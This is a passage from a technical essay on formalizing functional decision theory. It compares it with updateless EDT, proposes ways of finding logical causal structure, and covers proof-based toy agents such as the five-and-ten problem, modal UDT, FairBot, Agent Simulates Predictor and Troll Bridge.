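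| FDT with updating | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Updateless EDT and FDT agree in every column, but they differ in what they vary with the decision. In Neal's version of the smoking lesion, a rule to smoke raises an updateless EDT agent's probability of having the lesion, while an FDT agent holds that probability fixed. MacDermott and colleagues think that the two theories seem to diverge only in cases like this one, which philosophers doubt are well defined, and that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It may be adequate for making decisions, but it fails the "only" half of Yudkowsky and Soares's condition whenever an agent's rule is evidence about something upstream of the rule.

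EDT and the updating version of FDT also agree in every column. MacDermott and colleagues say that the two intuitively disagree about XOR blackmail, the case of the termite letter, but their formula for FDT with updating doesn't seem to produce the disagreement. The formula sets the agent's decision in a logical graph but conditions on the letter, so paying is still correlated with a sound house and refusing with termites, and the agent pays as an EDT agent would. To make her refuse, a formalizer would have to let her form a belief about termites from the letter first, then hold that belief fixed while she imagines each act. Tracing what varies with the decision shows that this order matters, which a table of verdicts doesn't show.

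### How the formula compares with equation (4)

Like Yudkowsky and Soares's equation (4), the mechanised formula applies the *do*-operator to a node upstream of the agent's act and doesn't condition on her observations. But in equation (4) she sets her function's output only for the input she has received, whereas in the mechanised formula she sets her rule for every input at once. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this change in a footnote and say they made it for simplicity.

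The change is harmless in transparent Newcomb. Suppose that an agent following equation (4) takes both boxes with probability $q$ if she finds the second one empty. One-boxing when it is full is then worth $990{,}000 + 10q$ and two-boxing is worth $10{,}010 + 990q$, so she one-boxes whatever $q$ is. In the red and blue rooms, where two copies have to press different buttons, only an agent who chooses a whole policy is sure to coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer policies, so the mechanised formula is closer to their intentions than their own equation.

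It is also further from them in what its variable represents. The variable in equation (4) stands for the output of the procedure the agent is running, whereas $\tilde{D}$ is whatever rule governs her decision. On a physical graph, the same formula describes updateless CDT, so it is a version of FDT only when someone supplies a logical graph.

The arrow between the twins also departs from Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, in which both twins depend on one function, so neither's choice comes before the other's. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to her twin's, though the twin could draw the same graph with the arrow reversed. MacDermott and colleagues considered letting each rule cause the other, but chose to model the world from one agent's point of view. This doesn't affect the payoffs, but it makes the arrow's direction depend partly on who is deciding, which is awkward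 for anyone who hopes to discover such arrows by studying logical facts.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge these departures, saying that they are thinking of FDT "in a slightly different way" and calling the result "a new definition". They also say that an agent can't yet find out, even in principle, what would follow from a logical intervention, and that this would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. We can use their graphs to check whether the right things vary with the decision, but we first need some other way to decide where the arrows go.

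### Finding the arrows from patterns of independence

*Operationalizing FDT* starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others. "My algorithm one-boxes" seems to cause "the predictor puts a million in the box", and not the other way around. The same intuition applies within arithmetic. Exactly two pairs of a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 are 2 apart: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. This seems true because of particular facts such as 27 − 25 = 2, whereas it seems odd to say that 27 − 25 = 2 because there are exactly two such pairs.

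The post proposes to make this precise by looking at which facts are independent of which, as statisticians often do for physical causes. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are correlated, but someone who knows B learns nothing more about C from A. If A and C are separate causes of B, they are independent until someone learns B. An agent with limited computing power is uncertain about many logical facts, so her probabilities for them can show the same patterns. She can draw a graph by intuition, check whether her probabilities have the independences it implies, and revise the graph until they do. The post says that a proper formalization would work without the initial guess.

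The standard objection is that different graphs can imply the same independences. Let $F$ be the output of the agent's function, $A$ her act and $P$ the prediction. Suppose $A$ and $P$ are correlated but become independent once she knows $F$. This fits both a graph in which $F$ causes $A$ and $P$ and a chain in which $P$ causes $F$ and $F$ causes $A$. Setting $F$ changes the prediction on the first graph, so she should one-box, but not on the chain, where she should two-box. Her probabilities are the same in both cases, so the method does not settle Newcomb's problem.

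*Operationalizing FDT* replies that real causal graphs are very rich, so if one fact doesn't cause another, some further dependence probably proves that it doesn't. In the example, suppose that $F$ depends on the answers to two unrelated hard sums. The answers are independent, but become dependent once she knows $F$, which indicates that arrows run from both of them into $F$. If the prediction were also a cause of $F$, it would be independent of both sums. If she finds that it is correlated with them, and that knowing $F$ removes the correlation, then the arrow must run from $F$ to the prediction. So the reply is reasonable in principle, but nobody has shown that the logical facts in a typical dilemma have enough of this extra structure.

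Exact copies are also a problem for the reply. If an agent is certain that her twin's output equals hers, she can infer either output from the other. Any sum that is correlated with one output is correlated with the other in the same way, so extra variables can't show which output is upstream. Yet FDT needs logical causation to get its answer in this dilemma. The two outputs can be treated as a single node, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but someone must first decide that the twins compute the same function.

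### Forgetting what one already knows

Patterns of independence exist only among facts the agent is unsure of. If she is certain that 6288 + 1048 = 7336, this fact is independent of everything else in her model. An FDT agent is often nearly certain what she will choose, so the method in *Operationalizing FDT* needs a way for her to forget a logical fact or return to a state before she knew it. For an arbitrary world-model, the post proposes nothing more specific than restoring an earlier state or somehow erasing logical arguments.

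It does suggest using a logical inductor, a procedure that improves its probabilities for mathematical statements over a series of timesteps as it proves more theorems. It sets the probabilities rather like market prices, so that no easily computed betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. The probabilities at a late timestep reflect what the agent's function returns, but those at an early one don't, so a formalizer can use the early probabilities to look for independences.

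It is unclear which earlier timestep of the inductor to use. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves open how an agent can forget the value of a logical fact without also forgetting how it is related to other facts. If the inductor hasn't yet worked out what the agent's function returns, it may not have worked out that the predictor's program simulates that function either. At that timestep the output and the prediction look independent, the graph has no arrow between them, and the agent two-boxes. A few steps later the agent might one-box. A formalizer would need a reason to prefer one timestep that doesn't depend on FDT's published answer, or the check would be circular.

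Demski gave a further reason for caution in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He wrote that researchers had so far used logical induction only to define a kind of conditional that is closer in spirit to EDT. Agents that use this conditional behave more like FDT agents in some problems, but not in general.

### Measuring what two proofs share

The remaining proposal in *Operationalizing FDT* doesn't need any artificial ignorance. It adapts an idea from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(X)$ of a string $X$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

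$$I(X:Y) = K(X) + K(Y) - K(X,Y)$$

The information two strings share is the length saved by printing both with one program instead of two. For logical facts, proofs take the place of programs. If the shortest proof of A takes 100 lines, the shortest proof of B takes 80, and the shortest proof of both takes 120, then the proofs have 60 lines in common and the facts are dependent. Since people often become confident of a mathematical claim without a proof, the post would extend the measure to heuristic arguments as well. A fact has a shortest proof whether or not anyone knows it, so the agent doesn't have to forget anything. The author still wanted to check whether the resulting graphs match intuitive judgments about which facts cause which.

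A commenter on the post asked whether this measure would detect only positive dependence. Two statements are negatively dependent if learning that one is true makes the other less likely. But a proof of A can't make B harder to prove. Writing the two separate proofs one after the other proves both statements, so the shortest proof of both is never longer than the separate proofs combined, apart from a few symbols to join them, and the measure can't be negative.

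How much this matters depends on what the measure is for. To decide whether to connect two nodes, a formalizer only has to know that the facts are linked, and negatively dependent facts may still have proofs in common. Suppose that a long formula defines a number that turns out to be 2. Learning that the number is prime would make it very unlikely to be even, yet the proofs of both facts include the calculation that it is 2. The measure therefore detects that the facts are linked, but not that the dependence is negative.

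An FDT agent needs the sign because she has to work out what would have happened had her function returned something else. If she one-boxes, the box is full with the usual predictor and empty with a contrary predictor that fills it if and only if it predicts two-boxing. With either predictor, a proof of what she does shortens the proof of what is in the box, so she can't tell from the amount of shared proof how the contents would differ if she two-boxed. Nor can she measure a proof that she two-boxes, because that statement is false and a consistent system has no proof of it. She would have to get the probabilities she needs from somewhere else, perhaps from a rewound inductor, which would again require ignorance.

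The measure may also yield too many links. Almost any two proofs in arithmetic share something, if only a few basic facts about addition, so a formalizer would have to set a threshold. She would also have to choose a proof system, since the lengths of short proofs depend on the available axioms and rules.

### Whether two systems compute the same function

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no method could find the right arrows, because there is no fact about which physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country write positive numbers with a minus sign, the two run the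 same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill concludes that whether the two physical processes count as the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret them. An FDT agent should then one-box on one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two-box on another.

A commenter on the critique replied that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that one can translate each calculator's states into the other's, and that this is all FDT needs. If an agent's simulation runs in French, she should compare the pair "one-box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two-box" and "deux boîtes". She and the simulation differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but these differences don't affect the payoffs in Newcomb's problem.

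This seems right about the calculators. If 6288 + 1048 had been 7337, the foreign calculator would have shown −7337 instead of −7336, whatever its users took the sign to mean. Its display depends on the sum under both interpretations, and this subjunctive dependence is the relation FDT uses. MacAskill expects the same problem to affect any account of dependence between different algorithms, but his example doesn't show that it would.

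His stronger example involves the US economy. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs an algorithm if some mapping takes its physical states to the algorithm's states. So many mappings are possible that a single system may run a great many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, then when she imagined a different output, she would have to imagine the economy changing too. This violates the "only" half of Yudkowsky and Soares's condition. Demski agreed that this problem is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, and said that a successful one must not have this result.

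A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay that repeats MacAskill's argument, proposed a remedy from the philosopher David Chalmers. On Chalmers's account, a physical system runs a computation only if separate parts of the system correspond to separate parts of the computation's state, and the system would also have gone through the right steps from other starting states and with other inputs. A chance resemblance between an agent's reasoning and a year of economic data would fail this test, because the economy wouldn't have kept following the agent's algorithm if its inputs had been different. The commenter would count the two calculators as running one algorithm with different labels.

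Chalmers's account helps when a predictor implements the agent's algorithm exactly, but predictors rarely do. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing a person's algorithm would change their brother's, or whether changing Claude Opus 4.6 would change Claude Opus 4.7. It argues that nothing could settle what one mathematical function would return if another had returned something impossible. The paper concludes that FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor's simulation is presumably inexact. A footnote exempts cases in which two algorithms' outputs are perfectly correlated, which is a large exemption because it covers identical twins and perfect simulations.

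In his comments, Demski had sketched one way to handle partial similarity. MacAskill had described a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and whether the agent is Scottish or English. Demski imagined a Scot who two-boxes for a reason connected with a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If this Scot had one-boxed, those 10% might well have one-boxed too, though this might not be enough to change the prediction. The example suggests that one could ask which parts of the agent's reasoning other people share, without deciding whether two whole algorithms are the same, but it doesn't provide a method for doing so.

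### Correlation, paradox and sudden jumps

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* considers whether an FDT agent could avoid impossible suppositions by using correlations. She would ask how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm returned a given output. According to the essay, this turns FDT into updateless EDT. If a gene correlates with two-boxing and the predictor looks only at the gene, the agent would one-box, although her choice has no effect on the gene. Letting only the outputs of other algorithms vary does not help either. Suppose an algorithm checks people for a lesion, and both damages the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. If the agent learned that her own algorithm returns "don't smoke", she would expect a better result from the checking algorithm. She would therefore refrain from smoking, which is the wrong answer for FDT.

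These are good objections to conditioning on the output. They are weaker against a graph derived from patterns of independence, because there the correlations are used to work out what is upstream of what. If the checking algorithm influences the agent's choice, it is upstream, and the *do*-operator cuts the arrow from it to the choice. Correlations can therefore guide where the arrows go without implying that everything correlated with her output changes when she sets it. *Operationalizing FDT* has only begun to address whether anyone can derive such a graph for logical facts.

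The essay also presents a paradox about what an agent has most objective reason to do. She plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to her up to now. He defects, and she doesn't base her choice on his. If she defects too, they seem to be running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. But if she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect.

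The paradox arises from using this one pair of choices to decide whether the algorithms are the same. In equation (4), the graph is an input that stays fixed as the agent considers each option. If both players compute the same function on the same input, then he cooperates in the scenario where she cooperates, and his actual defection only means that she will defect too. If they compute different functions, his choice may stay the same in both scenarios. A formalization would run into the paradox if it recomputed who shares the agent's function for each option, so a formalizer should check that hers doesn't do this.

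MacAskill raises a related worry that FDT's recommendations change abruptly. Suppose that a physical process inclines people to one-box and also puts money in their boxes. Because this is only a statistical regularity, FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that an agent inspects the process, predicts what people will do, and puts the money in the boxes. MacAskill presumes that defenders of FDT will recommend one-boxing here. A series of cases with increasingly sophisticated intermediaries connects the two, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change somewhere in the series should reverse the rational choice.

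A MIRI employee who had edited Soares and Levinstein's paper replied that in the simplest graph he could draw, the process is upstream of the decision in both cases, so an FDT agent should two-box throughout. Demski answered that every theory that maximizes expected utility has jumps like this, because a tiny change can make the second-best option the best. A CDT agent's choice can also flip when her probability for one causal structure rises slightly.

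In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs determine where the agent's choice would switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. Let $c$ be her probability that the prediction depends on her function, and suppose the prediction is 99% accurate if it does. One-boxing is then better by 979,000 with probability $c$, and worse by 1,000 with probability $1 - c$, so she should one-box once $c$ exceeds about 0.1%. The difference in expected utility changes smoothly as $c$ rises, but the choice switches abruptly at that threshold. Because the threshold is so low, two formalizers who disagree widely about how similar the predictor's model is to the agent would still usually recommend the same act.

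MacAskill could reply that if no fact settles whether the prediction depends on her function, $c$ isn't the probability of anything. Demski's answer was that logical counterfactuals might be subjective, as Bayesians take the probabilities in a decision problem to be, though he conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse. If he is right, a faithful formalization has to start from the agent's own view of what depends on what, and change everything that depends on the decision under that view and nothing else. It doesn't have to produce a single correct graph, and two agents with different views may choose differently while both following FDT.

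## Checking with proofs about toy agents

The checks on dependence all needed someone to decide what depends on what. A formalizer can avoid drawing a graph by writing the agent and its world as computer programs. The code then determines every dependence, and she can prove what the agent will do.

Researchers designed most of these toy agents as versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), before Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT. The agents are relevant to FDT because they compare options as it requires, by working out what follows if their own program returns a given output. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that searching for proofs also removes the need for a separate method of recognizing copies of the agent. If the world is a program that contains the agent, it also contains any copies, perhaps written in another programming language. A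 search through all possible proofs will take account of a copy wherever a proof connects it with the agent.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, worked out the standard example in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The world is a program U that returns the agent's payoff, and the agent is a program A that U can run:

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == "one-box" else 0
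    if A() == "one-box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

In the second line, the predictor runs the agent's program and puts the million in the opaque box if the program returns "one-box". The third line runs the program again, this time for the real choice, and the last two lines pay out.

The agent has the source code of both programs. It can't simply run U to see what happens, because U runs A, and the two would call each other forever. It looks for proofs instead, using Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. An imaginary device called a halting oracle tells the agent whether a given proof exists. The agent follows three rules:

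1. If PA proves that A does not return some action, return that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff $u$ such that PA proves "if A returns this action, U returns $u$".
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

The first step in proving that this agent one-boxes is to replace A() with "one-box" throughout U. The opaque box then holds 1,000,000, which U returns. With "two-box" instead, the opaque box is empty and U returns 1,000. PA can prove both results from the code of U without examining A.

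The last step is to show that the agent won't find a different payoff for either action. Suppose PA also proved "if A returns one-box, U returns 42". One-boxing can't yield both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove that A doesn't return "one-box". By the first rule, A would then return "one-box", and PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, this can't happen. The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and one-boxes. A similar proof works for the twin prisoner's dilemma, where U runs A once for each twin.

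The agent gets FDT's answer for something close to FDT's reason, since its act and the prediction change together because both are outputs of one function. But this only covers a predictor who never errs, because the agent compares payoffs it can prove, and it can't prove what it will get from a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that proof-based agents have trouble wherever chance is involved. Most of the published FDT calculations involve chance, so they can't be checked this way.

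### The five-and-ten problem

The first rule looks perverse, since it makes the agent do whatever it has just proved it won't do. It is meant to prevent a failure that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates with an easy choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program returns whatever it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If its search is long enough, the agent takes the 5, contrary to what one would expect.

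The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a system can prove that if it had a proof of some statement, the statement would be true. Then, according to the theorem, the system can prove the statement itself. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable",

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one might expect the system to prove such a claim for every statement.

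In the five-and-ten problem, let $P$ be "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves $P$.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in classical logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true.
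4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.

This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the 10 because it has proved that taking the 10 yields nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the 10. More thinking won't correct the mistake, since $P$ is true.

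Several simple remedies fail. Searching for short proofs first works in the five-and-ten problem, where the proof that taking the 10 yields 10 is very short. It can fail when the world is harder to predict, because genuine proofs then get longer, while spurious proofs can be short and don't lengthen much. Making the agent unsure of its situation doesn't reliably help either. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same spurious argument can still work within that 95%. And an agent that always turns left might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to end badly, and that expectation might be its only reason for turning left.

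A designer could also force the agent to try each action occasionally at random, so that it learns from experience. Demski and Garrabrant object that an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken habitually. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would not hire a habitual thief. An agent that learned from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that stealing is profitable.

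### Two ways to block spurious proofs

Slepnev's first rule, often called the chicken rule, solves the five-and-ten problem. PA can prove from the world's code that taking the 10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the 10 yields 0, it would have proved that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent would then take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The Löb argument therefore fails at its second step, because a proof of $P$ would no longer lead the agent to take the 5.

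Soares and Fallenstein describe another design, which has no chicken rule. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its policies and returns the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the outcome $10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so if PA is sound, no such proof exists. It then finds the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 and stops before reaching the lower outcomes, where a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing could mislead it.

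In one test, this agent faces a blackmailer who has its original source code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing. PA can't prove that paying leads to this outcome, but it can prove that refusing does, because the instance of the agent that the blackmailer analyzes would refuse too. The agent therefore refuses, as an FDT agent does in mechanical blackmail.

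Drawing on Benson-Tilsen (2014), Soares and Fallenstein argue that there is no policy that PA can prove this agent will reject. This is slightly too strong, because if the first policy on the list provably leads to the best outcome, PA can prove that the agent selects it and therefore rejects the others. But the search has stopped by then, so they are still right that the agent selects the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

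The design works less well for evaluating other programs. One example is a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High", "Medium" and "Low" yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never returns "Medium", and from this it proves that if the program returned "Medium", the outcome would be 3. If the search reaches "Medium" before "High", it will name "Medium" as the program's best policy. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a simple program is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it. But it is obvious what each output would have yielded, and the search gets this wrong. Both repairs keep an agent from acting on false suppositions about itself, but they don't give it a correct account of what would have happened.

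### An optimality theorem for fair problems

Later work restated these agents in provability logic, the logic of the box symbol used above. A *modal* agent's choice depends on the world only through what is provable. *Modal UDT* is the modal agent that searches through outcomes from best to worst.

The main theorem is about decision problems that are *provably extensional*, meaning the logic can prove that any two agents that return the same action get the same outcome. This is one way to make the informal notion of a fair problem precise. For each such problem, there is a true axiom such that modal UDT, using PA plus that axiom, gets the best outcome available to any agent.

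*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, in which modal UDT does at least as well as any given rival if its proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. Suppose the rival takes action $i$ and gets outcome $j$. Because the problem is provably extensional, modal UDT can prove "if I take $i$, I get $j$". Its search will either stop at this proof or have stopped earlier at an outcome at least as good. Since the axioms are true, it gets the outcome it proved. A further simplification replaces the special axiom for each rival with a strong enough axiom about the consistency of PA.

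Some problems may still need a stronger axiom than others, and no single agent does best on every fair problem. For any modal decision theory, one can construct a problem that gives the best outcome only to agents who do something other than what the theory would do in that same problem. The problem is extensional, because agents who act alike get the same outcome, but the targeted theory gets only the second-best outcome. If the target is a version of modal UDT, a version with stronger axioms can work out what it does and do the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares thought it intuitively unfair to punish whoever acts like a copy of the FDT agent, but the formal definition counts such problems as fair.

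The theorem fails if the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent instead of on what the agent does. For example, an agent could face a button in either of two worlds. In the first, it gets a prize if and only if PA proves that it presses the button. In the second, it gets a prize if and only if PA proves that it doesn't. A program that always presses wins in the first world, and one that never presses wins in the second, but no modal agent wins in both.

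If PA is consistent, it can't prove that a modal agent presses in one world and not in the other. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA were inconsistent, every question of the form "does PA prove this?" would have the answer "yes", and the agent would act the same way in both worlds. PA can prove this implication. If it also proved that the agent acts differently in the two worlds, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA can't do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

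This restriction seriously limits the theorem's value as evidence about FDT. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem is provably extensional because the predictor runs the agent. The theorem generally doesn't cover a predictor who reasons about the agent without running it, though Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to work from a mental model or notes on scratch paper.

### Cooperation by proof

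Löb's theorem can also help agents whose opponents reason about them. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can achieve mutual cooperation, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

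*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used provability logic to find more robust programs. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains what happens when FairBot plays against itself. Let $P$ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If $P$ were provable, FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so $P$ would be true. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. An argument of the same form leads the other agent to take $5.

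But FairBot is not a version of FDT. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets a payoff of 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. An FDT agent would defect against such an opponent, because the opponent's choice doesn't depend on the agent's. The proof shows that programs can coordinate by reasoning about each other. But FairBot never compares its options, so we can't use the proof to check whether a formalization compares them correctly.

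### Agent Simulates Predictor

The repaired agents do badly in a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent, so she instead searches for a proof, up to some fixed length, that the agent will one-box. She fills the opaque box only if she finds one.

The agent can check every proof that the predictor could have found. If one of them showed that the agent one-boxes, the agent would know that the box was full, and either repaired design would then take both boxes, so the predictor would have proved something false. If her proof system is sound, she finds no such proof. The agent verifies this and concludes that the box is empty. It can then prove that one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000, so it takes both boxes. A simple program that always one-boxes would have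 received $1,000,000, because the predictor could easily have proved what it would do.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's with the same drawback. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows only that her opponent is an excellent predictor writes down 9. The proof-based agent foresees this and writes down 1, so it earns less because it is better at predicting.

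It is unclear whether an FDT agent should one-box in Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor reasons about the agent's function, which suggests that her prediction depends on the function's output and that the agent should one-box. But she responds to whether there is a short proof that the function returns "one-box", and the function might return it even if no such proof exists. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* defends two-boxing on related grounds, arguing that it may be right because the agent's proof system can't establish that the predictor's is consistent. The commenter still worries that the agent proves that one-boxing yields $0 but doesn't also prove that it yields $1,000,000. If the agent proved both, the first proof could be dismissed as an artifact of supposing something false, and if it proved neither, it would have no such proof to act on. But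 it proves only that one-boxing yields $0, and acts on that.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a sharper test, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and going through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

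Let $X$ be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose the agent has proved $X$ and crosses anyway. It would do this only if it had also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0. It would then have proved two different payoffs for an action it takes, so its logic would be inconsistent. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and the agent would get −10. So if $X$ is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove $X$, so it does not cross.

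Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up. The agent reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to its choice not to cross, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe without proving that its own logic is consistent, which it can't do.

One commenter thought the reasoning was sound: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Demski conceded that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but argued that a chess player has to work out what follows from a move before deciding that only a crazy player would make it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move just because she never makes it.

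The problem is worse for an agent that uses probabilities. Suppose it chooses the action with the highest conditional expected utility, and follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would end in an explosion, so it won't cross even if its utility would be only 0.000001 lower after an explosion than if it stayed put. It can't be refusing because of a small risk that its logic is inconsistent, since it refuses however confident it is that its logic is consistent.

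An agent that learns by trial and error and doesn't reason about proofs can pass if it starts out optimistic enough about crossing. Some agents that reason logically can also pass, if they use a separate rule to judge what each action would lead to and proofs don't override that rule.

Troll Bridge is useful for judging fidelity because it resembles the smoking lesion without the confusion about desires. In both cases an internal fault would make the agent more likely to do something and also cause harm, and the agent refrains because doing it would be a sign of the fault. Demski calls it "the real smoking lesion" and concludes that proof-based decision theory is essentially a form of EDT. Under both theories, the agent adds an action to what it knows and works out what follows. Whether PA is consistent doesn't depend on whether anyone crosses a bridge, so the proof-based agent fails the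 "only" half of Yudkowsky and Soares's condition.

Eisenstat's example was originally a counterexample to a different proposal, to treat a consequence as genuine if its proof is much shorter than any proof to the contrary. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the example in purely mathematical form and argues that we should trust our intuition that the provable consequence isn't genuine.

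A proof-based agent needs the chicken rule, or a substitute, to avoid spurious proofs in problems as simple as the five-and-ten. But the versions in *Troll Bridge* all rely on some form of the rule, and the rule makes the bad proof described there possible.

### Logical inductors

A logical inductor, the market-like procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, seems a promising alternative because it leaves an agent uncertain about its own output. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a computable algorithm of this kind, which can assign high probabilities to theorems well before anyone can prove them. In *logical-inductor decision theory*, the agent uses these probabilities to estimate the utility of each action, conditional on taking it. For an action $A$ and a result $B$, it uses the ordinary ratio

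$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)}$$

This is EDT's formula with better probabilities for logical facts, which explains Demski's remark that the resulting conditional is closer in spirit to EDT. If the inductor finds a proof that $A$ rules out $B$, the probability of "$A$ and $B$" falls to zero, and so does the conditional probability. The agent therefore has to accept proofs about actions it may never take. According to *Troll Bridge*, a logical-inductor agent that faces the bridge repeatedly may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop because it has found the Löb argument.

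Demski proposed a solution in 2021, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He had an argument that an agent's beliefs about what would happen should match its conditional expectations, because otherwise one can exploit it through a series of bets. But he concluded from Troll Bridge that an agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. He suggests giving the agent separate counterfactual beliefs that match its conditional expectations in real situations but needn't match them in hypothetical ones. The agent could then believe that crossing would be good, and cross, even in the hypothetical where it has proved that crossing is bad. The Löb argument would fail, because it relies on such a proof keeping the agent off the bridge.

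It is hard to make the two agree in real situations without forcing them to always agree. Demski shows what can go wrong if the rules for counterfactual beliefs are too permissive. In a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box, a possible $10 in the large one and a perfect predictor, an agent might believe that its choice doesn't affect the large box. Whenever it one-boxes and gets $10, it concludes that two-boxing would have given it $11. It never sees what two-boxing would have yielded on that occasion, so nothing corrects the belief. The agent would pass Troll Bridge but could keep favoring two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so it wouldn't help someone formalize FDT.

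Demski considers bets that the agent gets back if it doesn't take the action in question, which might remove this advantage for the mistaken belief. He hadn't built a theory that does everything he wanted, though he thought the remaining work had a good chance of basically solving the problem. Even if it succeeds, the result wouldn't be a complete formalization of FDT. It wouldn't be updateless, and he left open how it would do on XOR blackmail, where FDT and EDT disagree.

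### What follows from a theorem

Unlike an argument about a story, a proof about a toy agent requires the formalizer to specify everything, so anyone can check the conclusion and see which assumptions it needs. The optimality theorem, for example, depends on extensionality, and readers can see that the argument for it fails when that assumption doesn't hold. In Murder Lesion, by contrast, two readers could draw different graphs and get opposite answers without either making a mistake.

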